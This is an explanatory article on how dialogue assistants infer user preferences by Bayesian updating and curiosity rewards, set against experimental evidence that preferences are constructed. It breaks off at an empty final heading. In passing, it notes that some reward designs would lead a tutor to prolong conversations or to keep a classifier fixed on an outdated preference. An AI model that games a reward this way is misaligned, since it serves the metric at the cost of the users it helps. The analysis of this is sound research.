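# What preference inference from dialogue assumes about users, and the evidence that preferences are constructed

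## What is assumed about a user when preferences are inferred from a conversation?

Preference inference is the estimation of what a person wants from what they say or choose. Economists have inferred consumers' preferences from their purchases since the 1930s, when Paul Samuelson proposed the method. Assistants built on language models infer preferences from conversation. The assistant asks a question, uses the answer to revise its estimate of what the user wants, and adapts what it does next. Some developers now train assistants with a reward for each reduction in uncertainty about the user. Elicitation is the procedure for asking, including the wording and order of the questions and the options shown.

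Suppose a tutoring program is about to teach a lesson on the circulatory system. Some students learn best by listening to an explanation and others by doing something with their hands, and the program has no record of this student. It asks whether the student would like to start with a hands-on activity. The student says yes, and the program sets aside its lecture. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor in a similar setting, using a simulated student with one of two learning styles. In one of their transcripts, the student answers the same question with "I'm not sure" and then says that stories or games usually work better. People often answer this way, and any method for inferring preferences needs a way to turn such replies into numbers.

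### Types, beliefs and answers

The usual method starts from a hidden variable, the user type, which stands for everything about a user that the model treats as relevant to their preferences. For the tutor it has only two values, "hands-on" and "lecture", but it can be much richer. It is a set of numerical weights on the features of news articles in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), and a paragraph describing a person's taste in films in *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025).

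The assistant cannot observe the user's type, so it assigns a probability to each possible type. This distribution is its belief. The belief before the first question is called the prior, and every answer changes it. How much it changes depends on the answer model, which gives the probability of each answer for each user type and question. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, define a user as a reward function, which scores every possible decision by how much the user wants it, and a separate answer model, which governs what the user says when asked.

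Bayes' rule connects them. Write b(u) for the current probability of type u, q for the question and y for the answer. The new belief is

b′(u) = P(y | u, q) × b(u) ÷ Σᵥ [ P(y | v, q) × b(v) ]

The new probability of each type is its current probability multiplied by the probability that a user of that type would give this answer, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to one. The rescaling divides by the sum over all the types v on the list. The new probabilities become the starting point for the next question.

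Suppose the tutor starts with a probability of 0.5 for each type. When it proposes an activity, 90% of hands-on learners say yes, and so do 20% of lecture learners, perhaps out of curiosity. The overall probability of a "yes" is then (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. After a "yes", the probability that the student is a hands-on learner rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. After a "no", it falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.11.

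### Measuring what a question is worth

To choose among questions, the assistant needs a measure of how uncertain a belief is. The standard one is Shannon entropy:

H(b) = −Σᵤ b(u) × log₂ b(u)

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2, or in nats, each about 1.44 bits, if it is natural. Two equally likely types give an entropy of one bit, ten give about 3.3 bits, and certainty gives zero. The information gain from an answer is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

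| Answer | Probability of this answer | Belief in "hands-on" afterwards | Entropy left (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| No | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A "no" gives more information here because hands-on learners so rarely give that answer. But the tutor has to pick its question before it hears the answer, so it calculates the expected information gain, which is the average of the two gains weighted by the probability of each answer: 0.55 × 0.32 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.40 bits. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the use of this criterion for choosing experiments to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. A single answer can leave the tutor less certain. If it had started out 90% sure of "hands-on", a "no" would have brought it back to nearly even odds. But the expected information gain is never negative.

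We can also get the same figure by starting from the uncertainty about the answer. As Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, expected information gain equals the mutual information between type and answer, which is symmetric. The tutor's uncertainty about whether the answer will be "yes" is 0.99 bits. Knowing the type would leave an average of 0.60 bits, so the difference is again 0.40.

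This version shows why noise in answers matters. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures for a game of guessing a famous person. "European?" is a good question because the answer is hard to predict beforehand (0.97 bits) but easy to predict once one knows who the person is (0.17 bits), for a gain of 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as hard to predict beforehand (0.89 bits), but knowing who the person is barely helps (0.88 bits), so the gain is 0.01 bits. A method that scored questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would rate the two about equally.

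A question can have a high expected information gain and still not be worth asking. If the tutor would teach both kinds of student the same lesson, the 0.40 bits gained from its question would change nothing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a question by how much it is expected to improve the final result, minus the burden on the user of reading and answering it. This score is a better guide to when to stop asking, but it still relies on a belief about the user and a model of how the user answers, so any errors in those carry over.

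### Where the assumptions enter

Four assumptions about the user went into the figure of 0.82, and each has a definite place in the calculation.

Preference inference assumes that the user has a type before the conversation starts and keeps it throughout. The term b(u) reflects this assumption because it does not depend on the question. The student was a hands-on learner with probability 0.5 before the tutor spoke, and the question changes only what the tutor knows. Rainforth and colleagues remark that the prior is usually independent of the chosen experiment, and Choudhury and colleagues treat the theory as requiring that the current belief be independent of the next question. Wan and colleagues write that the user type is "assumed fixed throughout the conversation", although their introduction acknowledges that users change over time.

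Some models loosen this assumption. *HyperTrace* (2026) draws a new preference state for the user at the start of each session, so the same person can want terse answers about code and expansive ones about daily life. That state is still settled before the first exchange. *HabitusMem* (2026) updates an assistant's record of a user as the user moves house or loses interest in a topic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lets the person's next state depend on what the AI system does, a dependence the tutor's formula leaves out.

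Preference inference assumes that a user's answers depend truthfully on their type. The figures 0.9 and 0.2 rest on this assumption, because a "yes" is evidence for "hands-on" only if hands-on learners are more likely to say it. At one extreme, *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user whose answers reveal the true values of the features in question. In the tutor's example, that would mean probabilities of 1 and 0 and a gain of one bit. At the other extreme, 90% of students might say yes to please the tutor, whatever their type. Their answers would then contain no information about how they learn, but a tutor still using 0.9 and 0.2 would raise its probability of "hands-on" to 0.82 after a "yes" and record a gain of 0.32 bits. Entropy measures the spread of the assistant's belief, so it can fall just as fast when the belief is moving the wrong way. Rainforth and colleagues make the general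 point that the method works only as well as the model matches the process that produces the data.

The calculation also assumes that errors are random. One hands-on learner in ten says no, one lecture learner in five says yes, and an error on one question doesn't make an error on the next more likely. Many systems also assume a particular pattern of error called noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often and err less as the difference in value grows. Independence matters most when answers accumulate. If the tutor asks two questions with the same error rates and hears "yes" twice, the odds for "hands-on" rise from 4.5 to 1 to about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. That is correct if each false "yes" has a separate cause. But suppose lecture learners say yes because the word "activity" sounds like a break from work. Anyone who said yes the first time will say it again,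 so the second answer adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.82.

The method assumes that the list of types is complete. Rescaling makes the probabilities of the listed types add up to one, even for a user who fits none of them. If the tutor's list gains a third type, students who like to watch a demonstration and who say yes half the time, and all three types start at one third, then the same "yes" gives "hands-on" a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.82. When types are descriptions in ordinary language, nobody can write out the whole list. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a small set of candidate intentions and revise it as the conversation goes on, so the probabilities add up to one over only the intentions the model has proposed.

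In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) find a measurement model similar to that of assistants that ask questions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people compare a language model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they favour. The method assumes that each person has a preference, that the comparison task captures it, and that combining many people's judgements recovers the signal. They consider this a reasonable approximation when people understand the criterion in the same way, their views persist over time, and the interface does not distort what they report. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse output plausibly meet these conditions. It seems fair to treat conversation the same way. Someone who needs a cable for a particular television, for example, had that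 requirement before the chat and will usually report it correctly.

### Why modellers make these assumptions

Much of the reason is computational. Even with all four assumptions, exact calculation is often infeasible. Handa and colleagues assume that a preference is a simple weighted sum of features, and still have to approximate the belief with a sample of imaginary users. Expected information gain is harder to compute, because it requires a separate update for every possible answer to every candidate question. Rainforth and colleagues call it "doubly intractable" outside special cases. It becomes manageable when a question has only a few possible answers, which is one reason these systems so often ask yes/no or multiple-choice questions. If questioning could change a user's type, the system would also have to estimate how each question changes each type. The system's goal would also be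 less clear. Carroll and colleagues show that when preferences can change, there may be no course of action that is best by both a person's earlier and later preferences.

Users also have little patience. A yes/no answer yields at most one bit, so identifying one product among ten equally likely ones can take four questions, even if every question is perfect and every answer correct. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use a good deal of extra computation to ask fewer questions. Assuming fixed types and independent errors helps because every answer then counts in full and the evidence adds up. If the type could drift, an answer from the first turn would be less informative by the fifth. And an assistant that can ask only five questions is unlikely to use one to check whether the user would give the same answer to a different wording.

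To estimate an answer model for one particular student, a developer would also need a record of that student's past answers matched with how the student learns best. New users have no such record. Choudhury and colleagues observe that information about the case at hand, such as a user's unknown preferences, is rarely available in advance, and Wan and colleagues designed their method for people without a history on the system. Without this data, developers use a short list of types and a general-purpose answer model, and numbers like the 0.9 and the 0.2 often come from a language model's prediction of how a person of each type would reply.

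### The rival view

All of this assumes that the user already has a preference to find. Slovic's 1995 review article, *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often form their preferences while being asked about them, from whatever considerations are salient at the time, instead of retrieving them from memory. Slovic borrows a comparison with three baseball umpires from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The tutor's calculation matches the first umpire, since it assumes that the preference exists and that people report it with some error. Slovic sides with the third. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such preferences to architecture, because it builds a set of values, whereas the older view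 treated measurement as archaeology, the uncovering of values already there. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, apply the argument to AI assistants, which they say typically presuppose an "expert user" who can state a preference on any feature when pressed. A buyer of hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, has no such preference to state. The student who said yes to the tutor may likewise have had no view about hands-on lessons until the tutor proposed one. If so, the 0.5 at the start of the calculation was a probability about a preference that the student did not yet have.

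## How do existing systems build these assumptions in?

All four assumptions are visible in a few lines of the tutor's arithmetic. They are harder to find in a trained assistant, because developers spread them over prompts, training data and the programs that play the user. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *CUPID* that work on personalizing language models often assumes preferences are static and hold across all tasks. The tutor study by Wan and colleagues, for example, builds this assumption into both its mathematics and its training set-up.

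### A conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, and the situation in which the model acts has to be described formally. A conversation is usually described as a Markov decision process. The state sₜ is everything said up to turn t, and the action aₜ is the assistant's next message. Adding that message and the user's reply to sₜ gives the next state. When the conversation ends, a reward model scores the whole conversation, and training makes the kinds of messages that led to high scores more likely.

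Wan and colleagues add the user type, u. The probability of the next state, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u), and the reward, R(sₜ, aₜ | u), now both depend on it. Two students can reply differently to the same question, and the same lesson can earn a high score with one and a low score with the other. The assistant sees the conversation but not the user type, so this is a partially observable Markov decision process. The assistant has to act on its belief about the type, written bₜ for turn t.

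Unlike the state and the action, u has no time subscript, so the model assumes that the user's type is fixed. A student's replies can still change during the conversation, because they depend on everything said so far. For example, a student who has just enjoyed an experiment may sound keener on the next one. But the standard for judging the tutor doesn't change. To let the conversation change what the student wants, as Carroll and colleagues do, the model would need a second rule that gives the probability of each new type uₜ₊₁ after type uₜ and action aₜ.

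Wan and colleagues say that training on the final score alone has two weaknesses. It is hard to tell from a single number at the end of a long conversation which early questions helped. And if most users in the training data belong to one group, a model can do fairly well by treating everyone as a member of that group. They therefore add a "curiosity reward" at every turn for improving the model's belief about the user.

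Training involves four language models, but only the tutor's parameters change. A second model plays the student, and a third scores the finished conversation. The fourth is a classifier that reads the transcript after each turn and outputs the belief, which is a probability for each user type. Developers can train the classifier beforehand or prompt a general-purpose language model to act as one.

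The classifier takes the place of Bayes' rule. The developers never write down figures like the 0.9 and the 0.2, so there is no explicit answer model to inspect. Instead, one language model, the simulated student, determines how each type of user replies, and another, the classifier, determines how much a reply counts as evidence. If both contain the same mistaken assumptions about how students talk, the tutor can learn to identify the simulated students perfectly, and nothing in training will reveal the mistake.

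The assumption of a fixed type also appears in the classifier's prompt, which describes the student's preference as "consistent across the conversation". Suppose a student asks for stories in the second turn and for an experiment in the sixth. A teacher might conclude that the student had changed their mind or had just discovered that they liked experiments, but a classifier that follows its prompt has to treat the two requests as conflicting evidence about one preference.

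### Rewards for a better guess

Wan and colleagues compare several ways of turning the belief into a reward. The developers assigned the simulated student a type, k, and bₜ(k) is the probability the classifier gives to this correct answer at turn t. The table shows four of the rewards, without the usual discount on later rewards. The last two columns apply them to the tutor from the previous section, whose belief in "hands-on" rose from 0.5 to 0.82 when the student said yes. The amounts are in bits, except in the accuracy row.

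| Reward for one turn | Formula | If the student is a hands-on learner | If the student is a lecture learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (DiffAcc) | bₜ₊₁(k) − bₜ(k) | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| Gain in log-accuracy (DiffLogAcc) | log bₜ₊₁(k) − log bₜ(k) | +0.71 | −1.46 |
| Reduction in entropy | H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Information gain | Σᵤ bₜ₊₁(u) × log [ bₜ₊₁(u) ÷ bₜ(u) ] | +0.32 | +0.32 |

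The two accuracy rewards are grounded, meaning the developer computes them against the user's known true type. They turn negative when the classifier moves towards the wrong type. The other two are ungrounded and depend only on the classifier's confidence, not on whether it is right. Wan and colleagues found that with ungrounded entropy rewards, the tutor did very well with one type of student and badly with the other.

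The logarithm matters most when the belief is badly wrong. If the classifier gives the true type a probability of 0.01 and a good question raises it to 0.05, the plain accuracy reward is only 0.04, while the log-accuracy reward is 2.3 bits because the probability has grown fivefold. The tutor therefore has a much stronger incentive to recover from a bad first guess. It also loses more for misleading the classifier (the 1.46 bits in the table).

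"Information gain", in the last row, has two meanings in this literature. In the previous section it meant the fall in entropy after an answer, but this study uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief has moved in any direction. The two agree in the table only because the tutor started from even odds. For the tutor that was 90% sure of "hands-on", a "no" lowers the belief to 53%. The entropy reward is then −0.53 bits because the tutor has become less certain, while the divergence reward is +0.65 bits because the belief has moved a long way.

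Piriyakulkij and colleagues show that when the assistant in their shopping task chooses a question in advance, picking the one with the lowest expected entropy is equivalent to picking the one with the largest expected divergence. The same holds whenever the assistant uses one consistent probability model to predict the answers and to update on them. This equivalence isn't guaranteed when a classifier reads transcripts. The classifier's belief might swing towards "hands-on" in one turn and back in the next, and the tutor would receive a positive divergence reward for both swings, even though the belief ended where it began.

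All four rewards depend on a change in the belief. The study also tests non-differential versions, which reward the level of accuracy or certainty after each turn. The difference is easiest to see by adding up a whole conversation. With the gain in accuracy and no discount, everything in between cancels:

[b₁(k) − b₀(k)] + [b₂(k) − b₁(k)] + … + [b_T(k) − b_{T−1}(k)] = b_T(k) − b₀(k)

Under a differential reward, a tutor that brings the classifier from 0.5 to 0.95 earns 0.45 in total, whether it takes two turns or ten. If the reward is for the level instead, every further turn at 0.95 earns roughly the same amount again, so the tutor benefits from prolonging the conversation after it has learned all it needs. Wan and colleagues found that non-differential rewards led to longer conversations. Differential accuracy rewards also have the theoretical advantage that adding them does not change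 which behaviour is optimal.

Suppose a student starts out preferring stories, tries an experiment and from then on would rather do experiments. If the classifier's probability moves towards "hands-on", the accuracy rewards turn negative, because k is fixed at "stories". The tutor therefore gets more reward by keeping the classifier on "stories". This never matters in training, because the developers define the right answer as the style they assigned at the start.

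### What the curiosity reward achieved

The clearest gain came in a task where the assistant acts as a health advisor, talking to a simulated user for several turns and then recommending an exercise strategy. Each user has 20 attributes, only 5 of which are relevant to the recommendation, and a fixed profile determines which strategy is correct. The advisor has to learn the relevant attributes without using turns on the rest.

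Before reinforcement learning, the advisor picked the right strategy 54% of the time. Training with the final reward alone raised this to 68.5%, and adding a curiosity reward raised it to 87.5% at best. Since both methods reward a correct recommendation at the end, the comparison isolates the benefit of the extra reward fairly well. Wan and colleagues suggest that the advisor trained without it had memorized links between superficial details of the training users and the strategies that suited them, which helped little with new users. The advisor trained with the curiosity reward had learned to ask questions to tell users apart.

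This task suits the assumptions. If the right exercise depends on an old knee injury, for example, the injury existed before the conversation, and asking about it will not change it. A rule also determines the correct strategy from the profile, regardless of how the user feels about it. The result is good evidence that a curiosity reward helps an assistant find facts about a user, but weaker evidence about preferences, which a user may not be able to report as easily as an injury.

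In the tutoring task, the student's learning style, either stories or hands-on activities, is closer to a preference. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to compare pairs of conversations, one from a tutor trained with a curiosity reward and one from a baseline tutor trained without it. For each pair, Gemini picked the conversation that better fitted the student's assigned style and, separately, the better conversation overall. A 50% win rate would mean the two tutors performed equally well.

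| Reward | Wins on personalization | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (DiffAcc) | 57.28% | 28.16% |
| Gain in log-accuracy (DiffLogAcc) | 75.95% | 54.43% |

These figures come from the July 2025 version of the paper, which revised the win rates. For one of the rewards, an earlier version gave 75.25% for personalization and 40.25% for conversation quality. Because the numbers changed, small differences between rewards deserve little weight, but the gap between the two rows is large. With the plain accuracy reward, the tutor became somewhat better at matching the student's style, but Gemini preferred the baseline's conversations almost three times out of four. With the log-accuracy reward, the tutor personalized far more with no loss in quality.

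The baseline had a disadvantage here that it did not have in the exercise task. Its reward model did not account for which style the student preferred, so training did little to encourage it to find out. The 75.95% win rate therefore compares a tutor whose training included the student's preferred style with one whose training did not. It also measures fit to the assigned style. Neither win rate measures how much a student learned about the circulatory system, and a real student who says they prefer stories might still learn more from an experiment.

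### Choosing questions at run time

Training a tutor this way is expensive, and the result depends on the simulated users it trained on. Earlier systems left the language model unchanged and did the calculation during the conversation. In the shopping task that Piriyakulkij and colleagues designed in 2023, a customer wants exactly one of ten similar products, such as ten HDMI cables. A language model proposes eight yes/no questions, the program calculates the expected information gain of each, and the assistant asks the one with the highest.

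The program calculates the gain from how each possible answer would change the belief. It uses a language model to check whether the answer is consistent with each product description, and records a 1 if it is and a 0 if not. The ten products start with equal probabilities, so after each answer the belief is spread evenly over the products consistent with every answer so far. The best question is therefore the one that comes closest to splitting the remaining products in half. If five of ten cables fit a "yes" and the other five fit a "no", either answer provides one bit of information. If only one cable fits a "yes", the expected gain falls to 0.47 bits, because the likely answer is "no", which removes only one cable.

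A score of 0 or 1 leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose a customer says no to a "gold-plated" cable without realizing that the one they want has gold-plated connectors. That cable then gets a probability of zero, and no later answer can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. With the tutor's figures of 0.9 and 0.2, later answers could have raised it again. Scoring answers as 0 or 1 is the strictest form of the assumption that users answer truthfully, and it also requires the customer to understand the terms in every question exactly as the product description uses them.

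Under these conditions, the method was more successful over 150 shopping tasks after three questions than two comparison methods were after four. One comparison method told the language model to play a seller and ask questions, and the other had it reason about each question first. But GPT-4 both played the customer, with the wanted product written in its prompt, and judged which answers fitted which products. Because the customer and the assistant shared a language model, they were unlikely to disagree about what counts as a long cable, for example. The method kept its lead when a similar product earned partial credit, but the researchers warn that assuming a single target could work poorly in tasks that need a fuller picture of what the user wants.

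*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) relaxes two of these conditions in a robot that puts groceries in a refrigerator. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a person might want their refrigerator arranged, so the robot starts from a small set of demonstrations. Someone who puts apples and grapes on the top shelf may want fruit there, or may want snacks there. A language model writes several candidate preferences that fit the demonstrations, and each starts with the same probability. The model then writes yes/no questions that would distinguish pairs of candidates, and the robot asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

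The answer model comes from a language model too. It plays a user who holds a particular candidate preference, and the program reads off its raw scores for "yes" and "no". The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of turning two scores into a probability that one beats the other, then gives

P(yes | q, u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score for yes − score for no))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "yes" gives 0.88. A surprising answer now makes a candidate less likely without ruling it out. The formula has the same shape as noisy rationality, since errors become rarer as the gap between the two scores grows. But the gap measures how strongly a language model favours "yes" when it answers as the user. If two people's preferences had the same written description, they would get the same error rate, even if one had firm views about fruit and the other hardly cared.

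The robot also has a sensible rule for when to stop asking questions. It makes a plan for each candidate preference and calculates how much worse that plan would be if each of the other candidates were correct. It stops once one plan has a small enough expected loss, even if it is still unsure which preference is right. For example, when the shopping bag contains only milk, it does not matter whether the top shelf is for fruit or for snacks.

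All this depends on the right preference being among the candidates, which Wang and colleagues call "an important assumption". They note that it would be enough for some candidate to lead to the same best plan as the true preference. They ran 100 test cases in which a language model played the user and answered from a written preference. The robot arrived at an equivalent preference in 58% of cases and asked 2.15 questions on average. It was more accurate and asked fewer questions than the methods that let a language model run the questioning by itself. Still, it was wrong in 42% of cases, even though every simulated user had a definite preference about categories such as fruit and vegetables.

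### Training a model to update like a Bayesian

The run-time systems keep the probabilities outside the language model. Another approach is to train the model to carry out something like Bayes' rule internally. Qiu and colleagues built a flight-recommendation task for this purpose. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the trained models to see what they had learned.

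In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which flight the user prefers. A flight has four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user type is a set of four weights, one for each feature, and each weight can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are at most 625 types. The simulated user scores each flight by the weighted sum of its features and always prefers the flight with the highest score.

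For example, a user might have a weight of −1 on price, −0.5 on stops and 0 on everything else, with each feature measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Flight | Price | Stops | Score for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.9 − 0.25 = −1.15 |

The user chooses flight B. Someone who cared only about price would have taken A, so the choice is evidence against that type of user. An ideal Bayesian assistant updates the probability of every type this way after each round, then recommends the flight with the highest expected score.

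Qiu and colleagues trained one language model to imitate this ideal assistant's recommendations and another to predict the user's true choice. The first kind of training can be preferable, even though the ideal assistant is sometimes wrong, because early in a conversation the true choice often depends on weights that nobody could have worked out yet. The ideal assistant's recommendation is the best guess that the evidence supports. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the two models, the one trained on the ideal assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, and the one trained on true choices agreed with it 69% of the time. A model with neither kind of training was close to chance (one in three).

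This measure favours the first model, because it scores agreement with the ideal assistant that model was trained on. The model's errors and the internal evidence make the result more convincing. When the first model went wrong, it put an average probability of 52% on the ideal assistant's second choice and only 17% on its last. The researchers also used linear probes, which are simple statistical read-outs of a model's internal activity, to recover something close to the ideal assistant's belief from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately from the first. By altering that activity, they could insert a particular prior about the user and partly steer the recommendations. So the model appears to hold a usable estimate of the user's weights, although no single layer or position in the text carries the whole effect.

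The researchers then shuffled the order of the earlier rounds, and the trained models agreed with the ideal assistant about as often as before. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one also had no significant effect, but replacing three lowered the agreement. An assistant should behave this way if the user's weights are fixed. The order of the choices should make no difference, because multiplying the same probabilities in a different order gives the same product.

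The order of choices should matter for some real users. Suppose a traveller has never thought about stopovers, chooses a flight with two stops in the first round, and decides while comparing later flights that they want to fly direct. Their later choices are then a better guide to what they will want next. The same choices in the opposite order would support a different recommendation, but an assistant that has learned to ignore order cannot tell the two cases apart. The noise tests have a similar limit, because the standard model already allows for random errors in choice.

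### The systems side by side

| System | Hidden variable | Can it change? | Model of the answers | Source of the types | Who answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor (Wan and colleagues) | One of two learning styles | No | Implicit in a classifier that reads the transcript | The developers' list | A language model playing a student |
| Health advisor (Wan and colleagues) | The right exercise strategy for a profile of 20 attributes | No | Implicit in a classifier that reads the transcript | Profiles set by the developers | A simulated user |
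| Shopping assistant (Piriyakulkij and colleagues) | The one product the customer wants | No | Each answer fits a product or rules it out | A list of ten products | GPT-4, with the product in its prompt |
| Refrigerator robot (Wang and colleagues) | A preference about where things go, in words | No | A role-playing language model supplies the probability of "yes" | Candidates that a language model writes from demonstrations | A language model, in the benchmark |
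| Flight assistant (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | Four weights on the features of a flight | No | The user prefers the flight with the highest score | A grid of five possible weights per feature | A program that computes the choice from the weights |

The systems differ most in where their types come from. The shop's list covers every customer who will buy one of the ten products, but not a customer who would rather buy none of them. The flight grid covers many more kinds of user, but assumes that each of them weighs every feature separately. It can represent a traveller who accepts a stopover only when it saves a lot of money, because money and stops can trade off against each other, but not one who accepts a stopover only on morning flights, because a fixed weight on stops can't depend on the departure time. The refrigerator robot's list is the most flexible, which also makes it harder to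 be sure that the right type is on it.

Simulated users also let developers compute a grounded reward, which requires knowing k. The tutor's developers knew k because they had assigned it. Similarly, when training an assistant to ask clarifying questions, developers can put the user's true intention in the simulator's prompt and reward each question for bringing the assistant closer to it. With real users, there is no written intention to compare with. The assistant can still calculate how confident it is, but nobody can calculate the grounded reward unless the user later provides some evidence of what they wanted.

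This arrangement also guarantees that there is a preference to find, because the developers gave every simulated student a learning style, including the one that replied "I'm not sure".

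## Do people have a preference before they are asked?

If the student had a view about hands-on lessons before the tutor spoke, the tutor could have learned it by asking the student to choose between two lessons, rate each one, or say how much pocket money each was worth. The answers would be on different scales, but they should put the lessons in the same order, a requirement psychologists call procedure invariance. If a person already places values v(A) and v(B) on options A and B before the question, they choose A over B when v(A) is greater than v(B), and name a higher price for A in exactly the same cases. Occasional mistakes would not by themselves lead people to favour one option whenever they choose and the other whenever they name a price.

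### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute found bets that make people do exactly that. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs like this one:

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
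| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

Both bets have almost the same expected value, which is the average result over many plays. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose one bet from each of six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Each student's answers for a pair therefore gave one of four combinations of the bet chosen and the bet priced higher.

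| | Higher price on the safer bet | Higher price on the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

When students had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time, compared with 6% for the opposite switch. Putting a higher price on the bet they hadn't chosen is called a preference reversal. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed on every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and those ratings were just as high when they later reversed as when they didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

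Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random errors could explain the table. Suppose each student has one true favourite in each pair, and the safer bet is the true favourite in a share p of cases. Suppose also that students make errors when choosing at one fixed rate and errors when pricing at another, independently of each other. The two error rates then cancel out, leaving

p × (1 − p) = (ad − bc) ÷ [(a + d) − (b + c)]

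The left-hand side has a maximum of 0.25, when p is one half. The figures in the table give about 0.29, so no value of p fits them. The two later experiments also gave impossible values. The test rules out only errors that are independent and equally likely whichever bet the person truly prefers, which is the kind of error the tutor's calculation assumed.

The psychologists' explanation is that people process the same bet differently in the two tasks. When setting a price, people start from the prize, because both are amounts of money, and adjust downwards for everything else, usually by too little. This inflates the price only slightly for a bet that almost always pays $4, but a lot for one that pays $16 a third of the time. When choosing, they have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature.

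A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The larger the riskier bet's prize was compared with the safer bet's, the more often people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize was unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses strongly affected which bet people chose but not which one they priced higher. This time people gave a buying price, which reduced the overpricing and made reversals less common, though most people still reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the other.

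### Real money and a casino

Participants in those two experiments never played the bets. In a third, 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel, after long individual instructions and with two chances to reconsider each answer. To give them a reason to price honestly, the experimenter used a procedure that economists had designed in 1964 and many later studies adopted. The student names a selling price for a bet, and a spin of the wheel produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the student sells the bet and receives the offer. Otherwise the student plays the bet. Naming a false price can't help the student and may hurt them, because someone who asks 500 points for a bet worth 400 to them would have to play the bet when offered 450.

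Six of the 14 students still reversed every time they could, and five did so some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic circulated part of an interview with one student, who three times chose a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600. He then priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550 points, and the safer one at 400 each time, the most he could win from it.

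Anyone who stands by such answers can lose points without playing a bet. The experimenter sells this student the riskier bet for 550 points, his latest price, then swaps it for the safer bet, which he says he prefers, and buys the safer bet back for 400. The student has lost 150 points and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this "money pump" to students who were reluctant to change their answers. Of the 11 students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything. It is hard to tell whether the nine who changed had corrected a mistake about what they had wanted all along or had decided what they wanted under pressure.

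Experiments on college students playing for small sums are easy to criticize, so Lichtenstein and Slovic moved theirs to a casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), published as a journal article the following year, describes 53 complete games that 44 people played for their own money at the Four Queens in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game, and seven of the players were also dealers. Players chose the safer bet 229 times and later put a higher price on the riskier one in 185 of those cases, or 81%. When they chose the riskier bet, they later put a higher price on the safer one only 10% of the time.

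The casino game also included bets with a negative expected value, which players could pay to avoid. If people just liked to ask high prices, or wanted an excuse to play, they would overprice these bets too. Instead, they seemed to start from the possible loss, and so disliked the riskier bet more when pricing than when choosing. After choosing the riskier of two bad bets, they valued the safer one more highly 76% of the time. This second result is less secure because the analysis left out 182 of the 530 pairs, mostly those in which a player had priced one bet as attractive and the other as unattractive.

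### Economists try to remove the effect

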